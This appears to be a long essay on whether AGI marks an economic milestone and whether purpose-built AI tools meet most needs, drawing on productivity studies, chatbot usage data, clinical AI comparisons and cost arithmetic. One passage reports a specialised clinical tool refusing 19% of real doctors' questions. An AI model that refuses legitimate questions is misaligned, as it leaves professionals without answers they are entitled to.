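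Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton University team that evaluates AI agents, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument. They think AI changes the economy only as people slowly learn to use it, so even AGI would not cause a sudden change.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. The paper uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it, and a reader can accept the description while doubting the prediction.

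They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is an invention, building it into a legal research tool is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool en masse is diffusion. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan used a version with four stages:

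- **Methods:** developers train more capable models.
- **Products:** someone turns a model into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
- **Early adoption:** people find out how to work with the product. Programmers first tried "vibe coding," in which they accept whatever the AI writes without reviewing it, and then learned to supervise it more closely.
- **Adaptation:** firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology.

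Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades and says it has barely begun, even in software. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric generator were disappointed. The large gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. All this took about 40 years.

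Narayanan and Kapoor applied the idea to AGI in May 2025, in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability has special significance and the effects depend on what people do afterwards. They say a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event."

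They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). No matter how much a system knows about medicine, it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. So they think the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world as much as a system. A laboratory test could never show that a model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because that depends partly on which work people let the model do.

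A person can doubt that AGI is a milestone without being sceptical about AI. In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said of OpenAI's o3 model that he knew AGI when he saw it. In July 2026, he told an audience at Google DeepMind that powerful AI is "a continuum rather than a discrete point." In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) adds that he is not convinced AGI is well defined.

Narayanan only partly agrees with people who say that AGI is far away. In his 2026 talk, he agreed that it is already here in one sense. He said existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if they never improved, as people gradually dealt with the obstacles to using them. But he also said that AI with humanlike creativity is still a long way off. These views are compatible because he treats economic usefulness and humanlike thinking as separate kinds of progress.

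### What happened when programmers used AI

Software development is the best place to test both arguments, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

The cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three such experiments, covering 4,867 developers at work, and found that those who used an AI tool completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The tool only suggested code as the developer typed, and today's agents do far more.

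Results from other studies differ on the size of the gain and on whether there is one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. It also cites a public-sector study that found no significant change, and another in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, which suggests that even a very capable tool can slow down someone who already knows the work well.

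He and colleagues' own study is not randomised, but it covers more recent tools and follows people for much longer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check, and merging adds the changes to the product. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and included 564 of those developers in their main estimates. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

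The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain. Two methods that compare people who had adopted AI only with people who had not yet done so gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

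The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests included many new features and bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. However, nobody measured what the added code was worth to customers.

Human reviewers did not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but this is a rough measure that misses many defects. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, reached $856 per developer a month, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

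These results support the modest argument quite well, though they are probably better than most companies could expect, since this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limits on its use. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in older parts, and the 12% gain could have been due to chance.

The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger argument. The announcement itself made little difference, and the gain came as people practised, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But ten months is much shorter than several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company had only sped up its old way of working and had not yet reorganised. That may be true, but if they count every quick change as early adoption rather than adaptation, no evidence could show that adaptation is fast. They would need to say in advance what a reorganised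 software company looks like.

### From code to finished software

A merged pull request is not yet something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared what happened next. These are their estimates for developers who use all the tools available to them:

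| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

People usually cite this study for finding that AI raised coding activity by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the 180% includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents cannot release software directly, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than the increase in releases.

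Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, so some people may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy project. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools that do not use AI and looked for signs that adopters were already becoming more active. They could not see most of the software that companies write for their own use. The study by He and colleagues helps fill that gap, but it measured pull requests, which are in the middle of the table. The gain at the company it studied may also have shrunk before it reached customers.

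Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. Many of the new apps may be poor, or customers may take time to find good ones. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, and only the second gives much reason to expect a delayed benefit.

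### A worked example

In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into three parts: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI mostly speeds up the second part.

Suppose a new feature takes 30 hours, with 10 hours for each of three layers, one of which is coding. An AI tool that makes coding five times as fast cuts it from 10 hours to 2. The whole job then takes 22 hours, so the engineer can complete 36% more features in the same time (30/22 is about 1.36). If checking the AI's code adds 4 hours, the job takes 26 hours and the gain falls to 15%. Even if the AI wrote perfect code instantly, the other two layers would still take 20 hours, so the engineer could complete at most 50% more features.

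If a step takes up a share p of the job and AI makes it s times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). The result depends heavily on p. Narayanan says coding was "maybe one-third of the work," but he and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found estimates from 9% to 61%.

| Coding's share of the job | Coding five times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.08 times the output | 1.10 times |
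| One-third | 1.36 times | 1.50 times |
| 61% | 1.95 times | 2.56 times |

An engineer who spends most of the day coding could more than double her output with AI, while one who spends it in meetings would hardly notice a difference.

The example assumes that she can spend the hours she saves on the other layers. Demirer and colleagues use a less forgiving model, in which the human effort at each later stage stays the same. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code arriving from the previous stage and the human effort applied to it. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. In their model, if A times as much code arrives, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

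(θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ measures how much that stage depends on the incoming code. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, twice as much code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

Both calculations assume that AI does none of the work in the other stages. The limit disappears if AI can also decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it. Many people would call such a system AGI.

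### Firms and jobs

The business figures also suggest that adoption is uneven. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues add that organisations are still trying to capture more of the benefits that individual workers get from AI. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. No more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single part of the business, and in manufacturing the share was 3%.

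These figures come from people describing their own employers, and "scaling" can mean very different things. They still fit the idea that firms can buy a tool well before they get its full benefit. But a rise from 27% to 40% in a year is quick, and the other firms may follow the larger ones.

If AI caused mass unemployment once it crossed some threshold of ability, programmers would probably notice first. Narayanan and Kapoor investigated several layoffs that companies had linked to AI and found other explanations. For example, the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and said AI was the reason, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was short of money. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. The form is weak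 evidence because companies fill it in themselves.

In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% said they had already made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Beliefs about future AI can evidently lead companies to cut jobs before the technology can do the work, so announcements of AGI could have real effects even if AGI itself is not a milestone.

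Narayanan and Kapoor also cite economists at the Federal Reserve, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. This change is gradual, as the theory predicts, but if it continued for five years, there would be roughly 14% fewer of these jobs than there would have been without AI.

Narayanan's example from outside software is translation. He says AI came close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same, partly because there is always more to translate. His examples suggest that present systems are unlikely to cause a sudden collapse in employment. The "won't" in the essay's title is a forecast that depends on people continuing to do the deciding and delivering.

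### The debt to AGI research

Some people object that useful AI is mostly a by-product of the attempt to build AGI, and they have a point. The developers in He and colleagues' study relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code, and many of those in Demirer and colleagues' study used OpenAI's Codex. Both tools, like ChatGPT, came from companies that were trying to build something much broader.

But a tool can be useful even if its makers were trying to build something else and failed. The modest argument, that AI is useful without AGI, can therefore be true even if AI became useful because people were trying to reach AGI. Someone who wants the laboratories to abandon that aim also needs to explain where the next tools would come from. Narayanan's claim that people could spend decades getting more out of existing models is a partial answer. It suggests that we would lose less by giving up the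 aim, though we would still lose something.

Another objection is that AI's usefulness does not show how near AGI is. This is true, but the modest argument does not assume that it does. Pieraccini already finds language models useful, yet expects other kinds of models to replace them eventually. Disappointing earnings do not show that AGI is distant either, since disorganized records can keep a firm from earning anything from an excellent system.

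### If AI speeds up its own adoption

The hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may help people adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, a coding agent can rewrite the outdated software that prevents a firm from using it, and other agents can test the result and write instructions for the staff.

This had already started to happen at the company that He and colleagues studied, where human review was the bottleneck. Within months of the announcement, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were, and the rough measures of quality did not get worse. Demirer and colleagues' model also implies that AI raises final output more when it helps at a late stage than when it gives an equal boost at an early one. According to Eastwood, Demirer expects AI to remove some of the later bottlenecks too.

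Narayanan and Kapoor have several replies of varying strength. One is that faster thinking can't shorten some delays. A new medical treatment may need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and a smarter system can't make the long-term effects appear sooner. This argument is convincing for medicine, but much less so for an insurance office.

They also argue that people can choose to keep humans accountable through laws and professional standards. Societies can do this, but a company under pressure from a cheaper competitor may choose not to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed most pull requests, but the share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

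Narayanan's reply about reliability is stronger for now. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that their ability rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these cases. Unreliability could become less of an obstacle as models improve, so his reply does not show that ability will never matter.

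Narayanan and Kapoor say that when AI takes over one kind of decision, people move on to harder ones, and their judgement keeps its value. This happened with earlier programming tools. But a system that met the strict reading of OpenAI's charter would outperform people at the harder decisions too. The claim that reaching AGI would change nothing in particular therefore becomes less plausible as the definition of AGI gets stricter.

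Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong if AI systems became able to improve their successors without human help, which might speed up progress enormously. In 2025 they called for early warning systems to detect this, and in July 2026 Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. His team has been giving agents unpublished research problems and a budget of a few thousand dollars, and asking the original researchers to judge the results. An August 2026 essay in their newsletter, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a very small sample, and what agents can do could soon change.

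The modest argument holds despite all these objections. The stronger one holds for systems like today's, so no company needed to change its plans on the day Brockman announced the AGI era. But it does not show that a system able to do whole jobs, including much of the work of introducing the system itself, would spread as slowly as electricity did.

Narayanan thinks that, for now, a firm can have only two of three things in an agent: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing jobs where mistakes are costly. A bank that wants to automate its payments safely would therefore have to use a system built for payments instead of a general-purpose agent.

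## Whether purpose-built tools meet most needs

A bank that wants a system built for payments could buy several quite different things. People use "purpose-built" for at least four kinds of tool:

- a model that developers train for one task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins
- a language model that they train further on one field, such as Baichuan M3 for medicine
- a small language model that they tune for one step of a larger job, such as copying the order number out of a customer's email
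- a product that restricts a general-purpose model, such as a hospital chatbot that runs on an ordinary LLM but answers only doctors' questions

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that many hospitals are introducing chatbots. Outsiders can't always tell whether such a tool is purpose-built or general-purpose. OpenEvidence, for instance, answers clinical questions, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. But TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the company has not published the tool's architecture, base model or training methods, so it might be a general-purpose model with a medical library attached.

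The claim that purpose-built tools meet most needs is much easier to defend if it includes products that restrict a general-purpose model to a narrow use. A company could build a thousand such products on the same model, and together they might meet nearly every need, but they would still depend on the model's general abilities. Whether people want a narrow product is therefore a separate question from whether the model inside it should be narrow.

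### Four ways to count needs

"Most needs" could mean most kinds of task, most people, most requests or most of the value. The newest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use software to categorize samples of conversations.

In a study of more than 1.5 million ChatGPT messages sent up to July 2025, nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that these were still the most common uses in August 2026, when multimedia, the fastest-growing use, made up 7.8% of messages.

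Three good purpose-built tools could not replace most of ChatGPT, because the categories of use are too broad. Gizmodo explains that practical guidance includes tutoring, creative ideas and how-to advice on all sorts of topics. Any tool that could do all this would be a general-purpose model.

Anthropic (2026) uses much finer categories and gets a very different result. It reported in March that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on its Claude website in February 2026, down from 24% in November. Perfect tools for all ten tasks would still leave about four-fifths of the traffic uncovered.

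Data from Uruguay show that how concentrated AI use appears depends on how conversations are categorized. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* lists homework as the most common use of Claude there, at 7.7% of conversations, and emotional support as the tenth, at 1.6%. The top ten uses total about 31%. But when Anthropic sorts the country's conversations by occupation, programming and related work alone accounts for 25.9%.

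Businesses seem to have more repetitive needs than individuals do. In its January report, Anthropic found that companies that connect their own software to Claude had become more concentrated in the tasks they use it for. This makes sense because a company's program may send the same kind of request thousands of times a day. OpenAI's consumer figures in *Signals individual data* (2026), which run to September, leave out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

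Needs also depend on which company's customers we count. Gizmodo reports that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, while writing made up 40% of work-related messages. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026.

Purpose-built tools could cover most requests and still leave most people with some needs unmet. If such tools covered 90% of all requests, and each person made ten unrelated kinds of request, the chance that all ten were covered would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so most people would still want a general-purpose model for something.

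None of these figures measures value, and the most frequent task may not be the most valuable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Likewise, a protein model that a few thousand biologists use might be worth more than a chatbot that writes millions of birthday messages.

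All of this evidence is also biased, because it records only what people bring to a chatbot. It mostly omits the needs that purpose-built tools already meet best, such as scanning barcodes at a supermarket till, and nobody has a comparable count of those needs.

People sometimes turn to a chatbot even where specialised software is well established. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026) ("Anthropic's latest report figures out the world's workers"), Claude received eight times as many tax questions on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Tax programs have existed for decades, but they evidently still leave people with questions.

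### The argument that nothing is truly general

Some supporters of specialisation deny that even human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with a computer, and that we think he is because we compare him with other people. They argue that we make the same mistake about our intelligence as a whole. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking and planning, and we don't notice the vast range of tasks we cannot do.

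Hassabis and Elon Musk have both objected to this argument, saying that a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, LeCun and their two co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so a real person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides may be right, since they mean different things by "general." The paper's claim that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources matters more to someone choosing a tool. That claim relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

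A toy example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and the rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111 and wrong for the other four. Any other rule also gets exactly four right. A program can be right more than half the time only if some sequences are more common than others and its rule suits the common ones.

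But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of those have no pattern to learn. The problems people care about do have patterns, and often share them. Knowing English grammar helps with contracts, recipes and love letters, so a model that learns all three isn't necessarily worse at any of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but say that unrelated ones can compete for a network's limited capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. Their best example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, whose designers chose its structure and training data specifically for proteins. They doubt that one system for folding both proteins and laundry would match it. They are probably right, though they don't test a recent general-purpose model on the same problem. A general-purpose agent could also run AlphaFold when somebody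 asked about a protein.

They also point out that some large models send each query to specialised parts of the network. This is specialisation of a sort, but it happens inside one general-purpose model, so a customer does not have to know which part handles a query or buy another tool when the subject changes.

Their proposed goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence," a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, much as Chollet would. This is an odd goal for opponents of generality, because such a system would have a very wide range. They would probably reply that the range lies in what it can learn, and that it would still specialise before doing any particular job. A radiologist similarly gets a general education before specialising, but she also keeps general skills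 such as reading.

### Small models inside agents

Researchers at Nvidia make a more practical case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one person. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

One argument for purpose-built tools starts from how agents work. An agent's software typically breaks a job into small steps and uses a model for each one, even though the agent may look like an all-rounder to its user. Many of these steps are repetitive, such as deciding which department should get an email or filling in a form that another program will read. They don't require broad general knowledge, and an occasional creative answer in the wrong format could stop the whole process.

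How needs are counted matters more as people use chatbots less for conversation. Anthropic (2026) said in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. One session might therefore count as one unusual need for the user or as several hundred routine steps for the software.

The Nvidia researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They suggest that a company move to small models gradually:

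1. Record the requests that its agent sends to a large model, and the replies.
2. Remove private information.
3. Group the requests to find tasks that keep recurring.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Train it on the recorded examples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 of them.
6. Collect new examples and retrain it from time to time.

The large model is important to this plan because it does the work while the company collects examples. The company may also train the small model to imitate the large model's answers. Afterwards, the large model can still be used for conversation and difficult reasoning. The plan is a good argument for using fewer general-purpose models, but it gives us little reason to think we could have managed without them.

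The paper gives a fair account of the objections. Larger models tend to do better than small ones of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. The researchers reply that extra training can bring a small model up to the required standard. Much of their evidence compares new small models with older large ones, but this often doesn't weaken their case. If a large model could sort invoices two years ago and a small one now matches it, the small one can sort invoices too.

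The researchers are less sure about cost. A company that runs its own model has to pay for machines and staff, and may not keep the machines busy, whereas a large provider can share its machines among thousands of customers.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey from a few months later, also recommends small models as the default, but recommends large ones for long documents, complicated reasoning and safety-critical judgement. The exception for safety-critical judgement suggests that narrow tools are not always the safer choice.

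### Testing and containing a narrow tool

The safety case for narrow tools is still strong, partly because they are easier to test than a system meant for everything. A program that sorts emails into 20 folders has only 20 possible outputs. A tester can run it on thousands of old emails and count the mistakes, which gives a good indication of how it will perform next month.

A narrow tool can also do less damage. An email sorter with no way to send messages can't give the police a false tip. But this protection comes from its limited permissions, and a company could impose the same limits on a general-purpose model. If the software accepts only one of 20 folder names as an answer, the model's other abilities make little difference to the damage it can do.

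Training a specialized model makes some failures less likely, and it may make testing more meaningful if the model then stays the same for years. The model still needs to be tested on realistic cases, because distribution shift affects narrow models too, for example when invoices start arriving from a new country.

Restrictions also have a drawback. In a test on real questions from doctors, the specialised clinical tool UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19%, while general-purpose models refused between 1% and 3%, according to Dennstädt, in *Medicine*. Some refusals may have been justified, but a doctor who gets no answer has to look elsewhere.

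### Doctors' questions

Some of the most direct comparisons between specialised and general-purpose systems come from medicine, and for several years the specialised systems usually did better. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters greatly outperformed general-purpose models that received instructions and examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a set of texts about diseases, using a measure that penalises both missed answers and false ones. GPT-4 scored 71.3, and the best system built for the task scored 90.0.

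*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that specialised products did better than general-purpose models. The general-purpose models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of questions. OpenEvidence, which looked up published research, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, which could run a new study on patient data, did so for 58%. The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

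All those results concern models that are now very old. In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence with much newer general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions.

One came from Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone Health in New York, and appeared in Nature Medicine. They used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 500 from a benchmark called HealthBench, and 100 that doctors had really asked. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the real questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had produced them. Dennstädt gives the scores:

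| System | Exam questions | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI Overview | — | — | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The comparison with AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, reflects badly on products that doctors choose because they are medical. Still, the gap on the real questions was modest, and the physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety.

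The exam results are weaker evidence. According to Spichak, peer reviewers pointed out that the general-purpose models may have been trained on the answers, and Oermann's team added the real questions in response.

The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenEvidence was better. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialities. They chose the better answer, or called it a tie, on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

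Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures. But physicians saw no difference in accuracy between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 in about 40% of comparisons. They found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% and less accurate in 15%.

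The real questions in Oermann's study came from the NYU hospital system's own version of GPT, and those in Feng's came from OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different questions to different tools, so each study may have tested its winning tool on the sort of question that tool usually gets.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench, and the same side came out ahead in each study again. The grading differed, though, with a panel of AI models scoring the answers in Oermann's study and physicians comparing them in Feng and colleagues' study. When Feng's team tried AI judges on the doctors' questions, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and usefulness. But the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so biased judges may not explain the reversal either. The systems had also changed between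 the two tests.

The independence of both studies is open to question. OpenEvidence ran Feng's survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers work for it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished the survey. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more strongly than the others did. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's team of hiding a conflict of interest. It says the team had asked for access to OpenEvidence for a competing product and published the paper after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal required.

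This evidence is too limited to say that either kind of system is better for doctors. Oermann's study shows that a product built for medicine is not necessarily better, and Feng's shows that a leading general-purpose model does not always win. Neither study tested the models released that autumn or measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in Oermann's study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

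Some doctors use both purpose-built and general-purpose tools. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion.

### How long a lead lasts

Specialised language models compete with general-purpose models that work on the same kind of material and keep improving, a problem AlphaFold largely avoids. Ghassemi says that general models, once large and complex enough to take in a specialist field's data, often overtake smaller bespoke ones.

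*Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, shows that specialising helps but that the advantage can fade quickly. Further training on medicine improved models' results on most of the datasets. But on one of the two main collections of tests, a newer general-purpose model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat one of these medical models, with a win rate of 0.559 to 0.552. The medical model still led on open-ended questions, 0.476 to 0.413.

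So a company that trains a model on its own field may get a real advantage, then lose part of it when somebody releases a better general-purpose model. *Medmarks* suggests that repeating the training on the newer model would probably help again, but the company would have to keep paying for training to maintain its advantage.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Critics of specialised AI often cite him. Goldfeder and colleagues accept his lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. They expect that designers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

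Developers can apply enormous computing power to a narrow problem without writing any expert rules, but few fields can pay for this. A company that makes a model for dentists has to recover the cost of training from dentists alone, while companies that make general-purpose models can spread it over all their customers.

### What it costs to sort a million messages

The price of the finished tool matters as well. Suppose a company receives a million messages a month and wants to sort them by topic. Software companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word. Each message takes 500 tokens to read, and the model's answer takes 20. Live Science gives the price of GPT-6 Astra at its launch as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. The monthly bill would be

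500 × $10 + 20 × $50 = $6,000.

Now suppose a small model would cost a twentieth as much to run, which is within the range the Nvidia researchers gave. That would be $300 a month. Suppose also that it would cost $40,000 to build and $1,000 a month to maintain. I invented these last two figures for illustration, and real ones will vary a great deal. The company would save $4,700 a month and recover the building cost during the ninth month.

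It would easily find enough training examples. About three days of messages would supply 100,000 for one task, the top of the researchers' range.

However, this result depends on which general-purpose model is used for comparison. Astra is far more powerful than this job requires. GPT-5.6 Sol, another general-purpose model, cost $4 and $20 per million tokens, so the same work would cost $2,400 a month. Compared with Sol, the small model would take just over three years to pay for itself, and by then it might well be obsolete. If a general-purpose model could do the job for less than $1,300 a month, the small model would never pay for itself.

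Next, suppose the million messages are spread evenly over 200 tasks, each with its own rules and small model. The general-purpose model still costs the same, because its provider charges by the token and the model can take a different instruction with every message.

| | One task | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, per month | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Running small models, per month | $300 | $300 |
| Maintaining them, per month | $1,000 | $200,000 |
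| Building them | $40,000 | $8 million |
| Small models pay for themselves | In month 9 | Never |

Each task now has 5,000 messages a month, which Astra could sort for $30. Even if a small model needed no maintenance, it would save only $28.50 a month, so it could cost no more than $684 to build if it were to pay for itself within two years. The company would also need 20 months to collect 100,000 examples of each task, or two months to collect 10,000.

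A company could instead train one small model to do all 200 tasks. If the model cost $100,000 to build and $1,000 a month to maintain, it would pay for itself in under two years. It would again be the cheaper option, but it would be a general-purpose tool within that office.

If other companies have the same rare task, a supplier can build one tool and sell it to all of them. Even a small share of worldwide use can be a large number. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study were about relationships and personal reflections. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the total as over 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million. The tasks nobody will build a tool for are those that are rare everywhere or differ a little in every office.

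Mistakes can matter more than any of these prices. If the small model misfiled one more message in every hundred than Astra did, it would make 10,000 extra mistakes a month. At 50 cents each, they would cost $5,000, more than the company saved. If the small model were more accurate, as a well-trained specialist can be, it might be worth having even if it saved nothing on tokens.

### When each kind of tool wins

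A model trained for a single task does best when the task is valuable, stays much the same for years and involves data unlike ordinary text. Predicting protein structure meets all three conditions. The case is weaker for a language model trained on one field, since general-purpose models are trained on many of the same books. A single-field model is easiest to justify when its owner has data that nobody else can use. TechTarget reports that Oermann's team suggests hospitals develop models with their own data and also use general-purpose models for less sensitive work.

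Small tuned models suit steps that software repeats a huge number of times and can check with little effort. They are a poor choice when the rules change every few weeks, because the company will have to keep paying to retrain them.

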